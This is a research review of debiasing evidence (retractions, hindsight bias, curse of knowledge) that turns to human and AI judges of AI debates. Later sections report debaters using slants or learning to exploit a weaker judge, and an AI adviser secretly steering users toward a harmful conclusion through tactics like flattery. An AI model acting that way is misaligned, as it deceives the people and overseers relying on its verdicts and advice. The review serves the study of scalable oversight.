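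If people weigh sources, trust should affect how well a retraction works, and there is evidence that it does. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were more successful when they came from the source of the false claim, and less successful when that source was credible. In 2013, Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci reported that people relied less on a withdrawn accusation against a politician when the person correcting it was trustworthy, while that person's expertise made little difference. Giving people a reason to distrust the original source can also help. In a 1997 study by Steven Fein and colleagues, mock jurors made less use of inadmissible newspaper reports when someone reminded them that the media may publish biased stories to increase sales.

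Doubt about the correction does not seem to explain the whole effect. In their second experiment, Ecker and colleagues asked 17 of the students who had received both the warning and the alternative whether they had believed the correction. The seven who doubted it or were unsure made an average of 1.29 references to elderly passengers, and the ten who believed it made 1.30. The sample was very small, and these students had received the strongest remedy, which may have left little for doubt to explain. But the relapse that Buczel and colleagues observed also suggests that doubt is not the whole explanation, since people relied on the claim more as time passed, apparently without believing it more.

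### False accusations against a person

Retractions may work better when the claim is about someone's character. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read a list of things that a man called John had done, most of them unremarkable. One was bad: he had an affair with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog hard in the head, or cut down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. Some participants later read that he had not done it. A control group read something neutral instead. Everyone then rated how likeable John was and answered questions that might draw on the accusation.

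| Accusation | Loss of likeability, not retracted | Loss of likeability, retracted | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Kicking the dog | 1.51 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Cutting down the tree | 0.69 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The losses are in points on a 7-point scale. Only the retracted accusation about the dog had a statistically significant effect, and Mickelberg and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The retraction removed about the same share of the damage for the affair and the dog. But the dog accusation initially did twice as much damage as the affair accusation, so its remaining effect was easier to detect. In the affair and tree experiments, further tests could not establish that the remaining effect was negligible.

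The answers to the other questions showed even less influence, with remaining shares of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.01, all far below the 0.83 in the warehouse fire experiment. One possible reason is that John's character does not depend on any single act, so a retraction leaves no gap in the reader's impression of him. The researchers tried to create a gap by adding a related fact to each list, such as John taking the dog to the vet for a head injury, or enjoying his view of the river now that the tree had gone. If unexplained facts were enough to make a retracted claim persist, the accusation about the tree should have persisted too.

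Other accusations have proved harder to undo. Mickelberg and colleagues describe a study by Emily Thorson in which a political candidate was said to have taken donations from a convicted felon. A correction did not fully repair the candidate's reputation among supporters of the opposing party. In an earlier experiment by Mickelberg and colleagues, a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or major depression continued to count against a patient. In both cases, the claim may have fitted an existing belief about politicians or mental illness, which the retraction did nothing to change.

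## Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge

A known outcome is true, unlike a retracted claim, but anyone judging how foreseeable it was has to reason as if they didn't know it.

Fischhoff's 1975 experiments tested whether people can do this. Students read short accounts of the war with the Gurkas, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 or one of two psychotherapy cases. For most of them, the account closed with a sentence saying that one of four possible endings had really happened. Each group read a different ending, so most of these students read a false one. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an ending was more probable if they had read that it occurred. On average, reading this doubled the odds they gave the ending, and the odds grew by a larger multiple for endings that had seemed less likely.

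The ending also changed which details students thought relevant. The account of the war mentions that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a 7-point scale, students who read no ending rated this detail's relevance 4.28, those who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who read of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, the ending still influenced which details they thought relevant.

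In a third experiment, he asked students to guess how other students who had not known the ending had answered. Knowing an ending raised its guessed probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when students gave their own view and were not told to ignore the ending. About 81% of the effect remained, similar to the share that remained when students tried to ignore the ending in their own answers.

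### Imagining an answer and remembering one

Fischhoff's students had made no prediction before they learned the ending, so they had to imagine what they would have predicted. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, call this the hypothetical design. In the memory design, people answer a question, learn the correct answer and then try to recall what they first said. Someone who guesses that a piano has 50 keys, and then learns that it has 88, might remember guessing 80.

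Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used the memory design in a study of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had.

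Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, compared remembered and imagined answers to general-knowledge questions. One question asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. Before learning the answer, people gave "Chinese", which is correct, an average probability of 13%. After learning it, people who had already responded remembered giving it 25%, and people who had not responded thought they would have given it 32%. Over all 25 questions, the average probability given to the correct answer was 55% before people learned it, 61% in memory and 65% in imagination.

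The memory effect was probably smaller because many people remembered what they had said about an hour earlier. Those who had learned the correct answers recalled 53% of their responses accurately, compared with 66% among those who had not. When they misremembered, 72% of their errors overstated how much they had known.

### A warning that explained the bias

Fischhoff then tested a warning in the hypothetical design. He described the bias to one group of students and gave an example in which people who knew the answer claimed they would have given it a probability of 0.60, while people who did not know it gave 0.50. He asked the students to look for reasons they might have had to favour the wrong answer, and cautioned them against overcorrecting. He told another group only that their responses were important and that they should work hard.

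| Group | Average probability for the correct answer | Excess over 0.526 | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the answer | 0.526 | – | – |
| Knew it, no warning | 0.622 | 0.096 | 1.00 |
| Knew it, urged to work hard | 0.618 | 0.092 | 0.96 |
| Knew it, warned about the bias | 0.631 | 0.105 | 1.09 |

The comparison has weaknesses. The people who did not know the answers came from the previous experiment, and the other groups had only 34 to 39 members each, grouped by the time they chose to take part. The warning could therefore have had a modest benefit that the experiment missed. Its failure is still striking, because it gave more information than most of the warnings about anchors did. It stated the direction of the bias and gave a fair idea of its size, so students could have removed most of the average effect by subtracting about 0.10 from their first estimate of the probability.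 The caution against overcorrecting may have discouraged them.

In *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996), Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell report that neither giving people full information about hindsight bias nor testing them repeatedly reduced it. Repeated testing might have helped by giving people practice, which a single warning does not.

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39 (plausible range 0.36 to 0.42). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias*, found a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35.

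Guilbault and colleagues' analysis found that effects were no smaller in studies designed to reduce hindsight bias than in other studies, but were larger in studies designed to increase it. This is a poor result for remedies in general, but, as with anchoring, the average combines warnings with other techniques, and the studies being compared may have used different materials. General-knowledge questions, for instance, produced larger effects than real events and case histories.

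### Recent replications

Replications of the 1975 study have found biases of different sizes. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) reported a d of 0.60, even though participants had been told to ignore the ending.

Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons, the effect was d = 0.12 (plausible range 0.07 to 0.37). The estimate is oddly close to the bottom of the range, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the whole range is well below 0.60.

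The other failed replication in FORRT's atlas, by Pinto in 2024, may use the same data as Seda and colleagues' study. Both examined depressive symptoms, and the atlas quotes a result from Pinto that matches a sentence in Seda and colleagues' abstract almost word for word. If the data are the same, the record consists of one clear success and one failure compatible with a small bias.

### Jurors and a flood

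Hindsight can decide a negligence case. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* explains that many legal systems require a court to establish, after harm has occurred, that the harm was foreseeable.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether an instruction from the judge would reduce hindsight bias. Their participants watched a slide show about a city that could pay for precautions against flooding at a drawbridge. One group watched a hearing held before any flood and decided whether the city should take the precautions. A second group watched a trial held after a flood, with the same expert testimony, and decided whether the city had been negligent. According to *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), a third group watched the same trial, but at the end the judge cautioned them about how hard it is to judge the likelihood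 of an event after learning that it happened.

According to the *Hindsight bias* page on GreaterWrong, 76% of participants before the flood thought it too unlikely to justify precautions, which leaves 24% in favour of them. After the flood, 57% found the city negligent for not taking precautions, and 56% did when given the judge's caution. The share of the hindsight effect that remained after the caution is (56 − 24) ÷ (57 − 24), or about 0.97.

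The baseline of 24% is the weakest part of this calculation, because deciding whether to pay for a precaution differs from deciding whether to blame a city that didn't take it. Sympathy for a flooded property owner could raise the share of people who blame the city without changing how likely they thought the flood was. The comparison between 57% and 56% doesn't have this problem, since only the caution differed.

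The caution came after the evidence, and late warnings about repeated and retracted claims also tended to fail. An experimenter could give those warnings earlier, but in a negligence trial a court cannot easily warn jurors before they know the outcome, because they learn that something went wrong as soon as they learn what the trial is about.

### Neuropsychologists and other diagnoses

Hal Arkes and colleagues had more success reducing hindsight bias in 1988 with 194 neuropsychologists, who read a patient's case history. Some estimated the probability of each of three possible diagnoses without knowing which was correct. Others learned which one was supposedly correct and said what probabilities they would have given beforehand. When the researchers also asked people to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right, fewer of those who knew the answer showed hindsight bias. This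 result measures how many people were biased rather than how far their estimates moved, so it does not show what share of the bias remained.

Fischhoff's warning had recommended nearly the same exercise by asking students to look for reasons to favour the wrong answer. But the students could skip it, while the neuropsychologists had to write something down. The neuropsychologists also had more relevant knowledge. A clinician can name a symptom that fits Alzheimer's disease even after learning that the patient has something else, but a student may have no particular reason for thinking that Aladdin was Persian.

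Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, likewise conclude from their review that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias. This is a form of considering the opposite, which should also counter anchors according to the selective accessibility account. Requiring jurors to do this might help, but Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, quotes a study of lawsuits against auditors that called earlier attempts to find effective remedies "largely unsuccessful".

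### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when judging what someone else knows. Fischhoff's students showed it when they guessed how others had answered. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named it in a 1989 study of whether a market would remove it.

In one experiment, a group forecast several companies' earnings from past information. A second group, who knew the actual earnings, then traded assets that paid out according to the first group's average forecast. These traders could make money by working out what the first group had predicted and ignoring the actual earnings. They only partly managed this, and prices leaned towards the actual earnings. The bias in market prices was about half the bias in individual judgements.

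A remaining share of about 0.5 is better than most of the warnings achieved, but it measures the bias in prices, not in individual traders. Prices can become less biased if the less biased traders trade more, even if everyone else remains as biased as before. The traders also had a financial incentive to ignore the real earnings, but it did not fully remove the earnings' influence.

In a better-known demonstration, from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford, people tapped out the rhythms of familiar songs and predicted that listeners would recognise about half of them. Listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The person tapping can hear the tune in their head, while the listener hears only knocks on a table.

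Knowledge of the song may not account for all of this gap. People who did not know which song they were hearing might also have overestimated how often listeners could name one. The two percentages also do not measure how much a warning would have helped. A person who tapped out a song and watched a listener fail would probably lower their next prediction, but the song might still seem just as obvious to them.

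Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that knowledge can also distort adults' reasoning about false beliefs. In their story, a girl called Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container and goes out, and someone moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Participants who did not know where the violin had gone put the chance that Vicki would look first in the blue container at 71% on average. Those who knew it was in a red container, which now stood where the blue one had been, put the chance at 59%. Knowing that the violin was in a less plausible place for her to look had no such effect.

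Later work suggests the effect is real but small. In 2014, Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt reported seven experiments with larger samples and estimated the effect at less than half its original size. Their result weakens the evidence that adults often lose track of a simple false belief, but has little bearing on Newton's tappers or Camerer's traders, who faced much harder tasks than remembering where Vicki had left her violin.

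### Whether there is an earlier view to return to

Fischhoff proposed that people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about the event. Once told that the British won, a reader sees the officers' new caution as a turning point and may never notice having reinterpreted it. A reader who then tries to ignore the victory still sees the caution as important. In the hypothetical design, the reader also has no earlier judgement to recover, because they never made one.

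The memory design allows a closer look, because an earlier judgement did exist. Bernstein and colleagues describe three ways in which the correct answer might interfere with it:

- It might overwrite the memory of the original answer.
- It might leave that memory intact but make it harder to retrieve.
- It might bias the guess that people make when they cannot retrieve it, either by acting as an anchor or by bringing related facts to mind.

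The difference matters for remedies, since only the first would mean that the original answer is gone. Some evidence suggests that it survives. Bernstein and colleagues cite two studies in which discrediting the supposedly correct answer eliminated hindsight bias, which is hard to explain if learning that answer had destroyed the original. In other studies, the bias was larger when people received the correct answer three times instead of once, and smaller when they tried to recall their own answer a week after learning the correct one instead of immediately. Both results fit the idea that the two memories compete and the stronger one has more influence.

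Discrediting the answer had a very different effect from retracting the claim in the warehouse fire experiments, where people kept using the claim. One likely reason is that the height of the Eiffel Tower does not explain anything else in a questionnaire, so withdrawing it leaves nothing else unexplained, whereas retracting the cause of the fire left the fire without an explanation.

Yopchick and Kim (2012) found evidence that knowing an outcome biases judgment partly through the facts that fit the outcome. Their participants read about a fictional battle and judged how likely each side's victory would have seemed to someone who did not know the result. Knowing the winner produced hindsight bias when the account included a relevant detail, such as the winning side's superior discipline, but not when the detail was irrelevant. When the disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and participants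 who knew the result gave that defeat a lower likelihood than participants who did not.

This process may be less automatic than Fischhoff supposed. In two studies that Bernstein and colleagues describe, people showed less hindsight bias, or none, when they had to keep letters or digits in mind. This suggests that fitting the answer into one's other knowledge takes effort. But participants were under the same load when they tried to recall their own answers, so the studies cannot show which step the load disrupted.

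### When the outcome is evidence

People should sometimes change their minds after learning an outcome. Fischhoff gives the example of someone who knows of four wars just like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkas won. If the Gurkas win a fifth, that person can reasonably put the Gurkas' chance in the next such war above 50%. A simple count gives three out of five, or 60%. The person may also have learned something about mountain warfare.

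Whether such a change is an error depends on the question. Suppose, as an invented example, that a juror thinks the yearly risk of a flood at a bridge was either 4% or 14%, and considers these equally likely. The juror's estimate is 9%, just below the 10% at which Kamin and Rachlinski's participants were supposed to find the city negligent. A flood is three and a half times as likely if the risk was 14%, so after one occurs the estimate should rise:

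(14 ÷ 18) × 14% + (4 ÷ 18) × 4% ≈ 11.8%

The 11.8% figure is a better estimate of the real risk, and a sensible city would use it when planning for next winter. But if the city had the same information as the juror before the flood, it could only have estimated the risk at 9%. A juror who finds the city negligent because 11.8% is above the threshold has estimated the flood risk correctly but is judging the city by a figure it could not have known at the time.

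The outcome can also be evidence about the decision. If the juror does not know whether the city ignored an engineer's report, a flood makes it more likely that there were warning signs the city could have ignored. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have not dealt systematically with this use of outcomes.

A similar argument applies to people who have forgotten their own answers. Someone who usually gets questions right can reasonably guess that a forgotten answer was correct. This would justify some of the bias in memory experiments, but not much of the bias Fischhoff found. His participants had given the correct answers an average probability of only 0.55, though they may not have realised that he had included misleading questions.

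The same process can produce both learning and hindsight bias. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, describe an earlier study in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some of the true values. Their memories of their estimates moved towards the truth, even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. They also became better at estimating values for new objects of that kind.

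One way to separate the two is to give the original evidence to people who do not know the outcome. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence officers, as recounted by former members of the service. Cadets receive disguised versions of the reports available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and estimate how likely an attack is. Year after year they fail to predict it, even though that intelligence failure is a standard part of their studies. Better analysts might have predicted it, but the reports were evidently less clear than they look to anyone who knows that the war came.

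## Human judges of AI debates with slanted arguments

Unlike the Israeli cadets, who could read the original reports, the judge in an AI debate often sees only what the two debaters choose to mention, in the debaters' own words. Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater wins more verdicts by slanting its case, which means arguing in a style designed to exploit a known bias.

### Four mysteries and four kinds of slant

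The debates were about four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. A guest called Fiona Duncan took it, and one clue is the marks that pointed heels leave in a carpet. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. In the necklace story, that suspect was a colonel with large pockets in his baggy suit.

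Each debater gave three short speeches: an account of the facts, an accusation and a rebuttal. Neither was allowed to invent facts. The researchers generated one plain debate per story, then made slanted versions by regenerating one side's accusation and rebuttal. They applied four kinds of slant to each side in turn and made two versions of each combination. That makes 16 slanted debates and one plain one per story, or 68 in total.

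| Slant | What the slanted side did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact or interpretation | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a faulty form of argument, such as distorting the other side's position | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
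| Length | Added a second reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

In the "anchoring" slant, the debater chose one point, such as a hole in an alibi, and treated everything said later as a question of whether it outweighed that point. This is closer to the emphasis frames that political scientists study than to classic anchoring experiments, in which people see a number, such as one from a wheel of fortune, before making an estimate. The length slant had the largest estimated effect of the four, but it is an odd kind of bias, because a second reason with new facts is extra evidence, and a judge who gives it weight may be reasoning well.

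### How far the verdicts moved

The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate without reading the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit. The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when its own case was slanted and 49.7% when its opponent's was. The average shift towards the slanted side was half that gap, or 8.6 points, with a plausible range from 2.9 to 14.2. Chance alone would produce a shift this large about twice in a thousand experiments. No single slant had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 judges saw each of the four. The results also gave no sign that some slants worked better than others.

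The 8.6 points come from a model that assumes a slant helps either speaker equally:

log-odds of choosing the first speaker = 0.448 + 0.366 × X

Here X is 1 if the first speaker's case is slanted, −1 if the second speaker's is, and 0 in a plain debate. The model implies that the first speaker should win 61.0% of plain debates, but it won 70.8%, more than when its own case was slanted. At face value, slanting helped only the second speaker. But only 72 people judged plain debates, so the plausible range for the 70.8% is roughly 60% to 81%, and the difference may be due to chance.

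The researchers also screened the slanted debates in advance, using six AI models as judges. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the slanted side and none switched away, and otherwise had it regenerated. The 8.6 points therefore come from slants that had already swayed at least one AI model, and an arbitrary piece of jargon would probably have less effect. However, an AI system trained to win debates also keeps what works, and it could try many more variations than these researchers did.

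Judges identified the culprit in about 51% of plain debates and 52% of slanted ones, barely better than a coin toss. The researchers slanted the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so average accuracy did not fall. But the honest side had no measurable advantage even without a slant, so the experiment cannot show whether a slant would overturn a verdict when the honest side clearly has the better case. It also doesn't test the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because the debaters didn't lie about the facts.

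Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the honest side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, so those stories may have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in those two stories, and 51% and 29% in the other two. To separate order from difficulty, the researchers would have to swap the speaking order within each story.

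### Judges who said they noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any biased debating. Of those who had read a slanted debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% of judges of slanted debates correctly named the slanted side, and 11% correctly named the kind of slant. Judges who correctly named the slanted side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

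We can't conclude that noticing a slant protects people from it, because judges weren't randomly assigned to notice, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The judges also answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so the verdicts could have influenced their answers. Someone who has just voted against a debater has a reason to call that debater biased. Dividing the judges into three groups makes this influence look likely.

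| Judges of slanted debates | Number | Chose the slanted side |
|---|---|---|
| Reported no bias | 133 | 53% |
| Reported bias and named the slanted side | 88 | 48% |
| Reported bias but did not name the slanted side | 76 | 80% |

The judges who correctly named the slanted side differed by only six points from those who had noticed no slant, a difference well within chance. Most of the gap between 48% and 63% comes from the third group. Many people in that group had probably voted for the slanted side and then decided that its opponent was the biased one, but the group also includes people who blamed both sides or were unsure.

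Telling judges which side was slanted did not make them more accurate either (52% against 51%). It could hardly have helped in this experiment, because the slanted side was right half the time. Distrusting slanted arguments helps judges find the truth only if dishonest debaters use slants more than honest ones do. If training rewards both debaters for winning, both may learn to use slants.

Judges who said they were familiar with the kind of slant in their debate chose the slanted side as often as other judges did. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the slant either. When one side was slanted, 69% of the judges who based their verdict on physical evidence chose that side. These judges were right 77% of the time overall, compared with 46% for the rest, but their accuracy came largely from the necklace story, where the physical evidence pointed to the culprit.

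*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), a study of emotional language, has the same ambiguity. People were slightly worse at detecting fallacies in arguments that an AI model had reworded to be more emotional, and they rated arguments as more convincing when they detected no fallacy. They may have been convinced because they missed the fallacy, or they may not have looked for one in an argument they already found convincing.

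### An opponent who never objected

When the researchers slanted one side, they left the other side's speeches as they had been in the plain debate, so no judge in the experiment heard an opponent point out a slant. Even in the plain debates, the debaters had replied to a fixed summary of the opposing case instead of its actual wording. Fiona Duncan's accuser could argue that large pockets prove nothing, but could not complain that the other side had described them in forensic language.

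The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of a slant that nobody has pointed out. Nobody has measured the shift that is left after an opponent objects, so the remaining share can't be calculated. The opponent's speech was written before the slant existed, which gave the opponent no real opportunity to respond to it, although Liu and colleagues conclude that slanted arguments can influence verdicts even when the other side has that opportunity.

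A real opponent could answer some of these slants on substance by restating a position the other side had distorted, translating the jargon into plain English or rebutting the second reason. Repeated emphasis on a true and relevant fact is harder to answer because, like a frame, it gives an opponent nothing to refute.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which slant to use, so the experiment does not show that AI systems would learn these techniques by themselves. There is some evidence that they would learn something similar. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker AI model as judge. The training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

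### Debates that corrected mistaken beliefs

Other experiments have found that debate helps biased judges, but the bias was a mistaken belief the judge already held. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five experiments on scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance.

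The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with the adviser is less clear. The debate group started 10 points below the adviser group and finished 9 points above it, so part of its rise could be recovery from an unusually poor start. The final gap is also modest for groups of this size.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. People with mainstream views finished at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with the adviser, a clear benefit for debate. The sceptics finished at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with the adviser,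 a difference that could be chance.

Much of the advantage of debates over a single adviser came from protecting people who were already right. People who started with the correct answer abandoned it about half the time when a single adviser argued for a false one. In debates, a second AI system defended the correct answer. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates ended with a switch from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of adviser sessions.

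*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a standard that is harder to beat than an adviser who is wrong half the time. In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language after talking to an AI model whose own answer was correct for three of every four questions. The participants knew that the model was usually right. Before the conversation, half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

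Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The difference was not significant, and anyone who had accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, but it mainly made people less inclined to follow the model in general. The odds they gave its answer rose about threefold during the conversation, compared with fivefold in the other group, and there was no clear sign that they got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Early warnings about repeated claims had much the same effect. In the second study, participants could check the model's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

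An opponent can contradict a mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft by pointing out that Concorde carried passengers for decades, but such facts do not help a judge discount a debater's jargon or emphasis. None of these three experiments had one debater argue with a slant and the other in a plain style, so their results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues.

### Errors that judges share

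Using several judges removes some kinds of error but not others. Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants into panels and weighted each judge's vote by their confidence. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out.

If a slant pushes every judge the same way, adding judges can amplify its effect instead of averaging it out. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched, and a slant raises one side's chance of winning each judge's vote from 50% to 58.6%. With one judge, the slanted side wins 58.6% of debates. With 101 judges who vote independently and are all equally susceptible, it wins a majority about 96% of the time.

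*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, addresses systematic errors of this kind. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it argues that such errors could let dishonest debaters win and that juries of diverse judges might reduce the risk. Diversity would help only to the extent that different judges fall for different slants. The participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment differed in their prior beliefs, but this doesn't show that they would also respond differently to jargon.

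AI judges would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that debate made some more accurate and others less. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of one model deliberated in panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

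### Pointing out an AI system's tactics outside a debate

The closest evidence on what an objection might achieve comes from conversations with a single AI system. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask an AI model for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful conclusion. Some of them saw manipulative tactics such as flattery labelled in the chat window as they occurred, with explanations of how each tactic might work and what aim it could serve. These people's beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim, a remaining share of about 0.22.

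The labels worked much better than most warnings about anchors or known outcomes have. But participants also learned from them that the adviser had a hidden and harmful aim, which is a good reason to distrust everything it recommends, and the experiment did not separate this effect from that of naming flattery. The labels also came from the chat software, which had no stake in the outcome, whereas an opponent in a debate has an obvious interest in accusing the other side. And since every participant had a manipulative adviser, the experiment could not show whether the same labels would make people reject honest advice.

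Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. Some had already recognised that the model was manipulating them, and the labels added little for them. Another had felt pushed without knowing how, and found the labels made this clearer. The researchers then made the model's manipulation subtler, so their result applies to influences that people might otherwise miss.

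A plain announcement did much less in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants were told that the model would try to persuade them, compared with an estimated fall of about 10.9 points without the announcement. The remaining share of the effect is therefore roughly 0.84, and the data are consistent with the announcement not reducing the effect at all. The conversations were much less effective only when the model had to argue without facts or reasoned counterarguments. People persuaded by evidence have little reason to change their minds when they learn that someone wanted to persuade them.

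*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a more specific warning, which also told people which side of a question the model had been instructed to support. People still can't tell from this warning how much the model has shifted their views.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could reuse Liu and colleagues' slanted debates and vary only the opponent's rebuttal. In one version, the opponent would name the slant and explain how it might affect the judge. In another, it would answer the slanted side's points without mentioning the slant. In a third, it would keep its original speech and do neither. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

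Researchers have studied parts of it outside AI debate. *Enhancing misinformation correction* describes two methods for helping people who have read false information, which are explaining belief perseverance to them and refuting the false claims with arguments. These resemble the first two versions of the opponent, but an educator or fact-checker delivers them, and they target a false belief. In experiments on public discussions about vaccination, psychologists found that exposing a speaker's rhetorical technique reduced the speaker's influence about as much as giving the facts did. But one of the techniques was to demand that a vaccine be perfectly safe, and explaining what is wrong with that demand also rebuts the speaker's argument. Pointing out jargon or emphasis would be a purer test of exposing technique.

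The rebuttals would need to be about the same length, since extra length may sway judges. The experiment should also include plain debates in which the opponent complains of a slant that isn't there. Almost half of the judges of plain debates thought they had noticed bias without anyone suggesting it, so a false accusation might well succeed. If false accusations won as many votes as true ones, training would teach debaters to accuse each other whether or not the accusation was true.

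It would also take many more judges than the 297 who judged slanted debates for Liu and colleagues. If naming the slant removed its effect completely, about 1,000 judges would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an opponent who names it and one who keeps the original speech. If naming it removed only half of the effect, it would take about 4,000. Liu and colleagues paid each judge a base rate of $4.50, so 4,000 judges would cost around $18,000 in base payments.

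## Language models as judges told to ignore a bias

Training an AI system through debate takes many thousands of verdicts, so the judge is often another AI model. Developers can put a warning in every judge's prompt (the text a model receives before it answers). Many prompts already tell the judge to be objective or to ignore some influence. The evidence that these instructions work is mixed, as it is for people.

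### A score left by an earlier judge

Software that sends a text back for revision may leave the previous score in the next judge's prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

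Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw this extra information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. Claude's pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points. The judges did not know that the score was random, and a real low score would be some evidence of a weak text, so part of the shift may have been reasonable.

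The researchers then tried two instructions on GPT-4.1, using a single text. The first was to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and anything else about revisions. The second was to assess each marking criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score.

| Added instruction | Score without the extra information | Score with it | Shift | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 1.00 |
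| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 1.07 |
| Assess each criterion first | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 1.48 |

The warning did not reduce the shift, and step-by-step assessment increased it. Without the warning, ratings rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score. With the warning, they no longer rose with the previous score, but they were still lower than when the judge knew of no earlier attempt.

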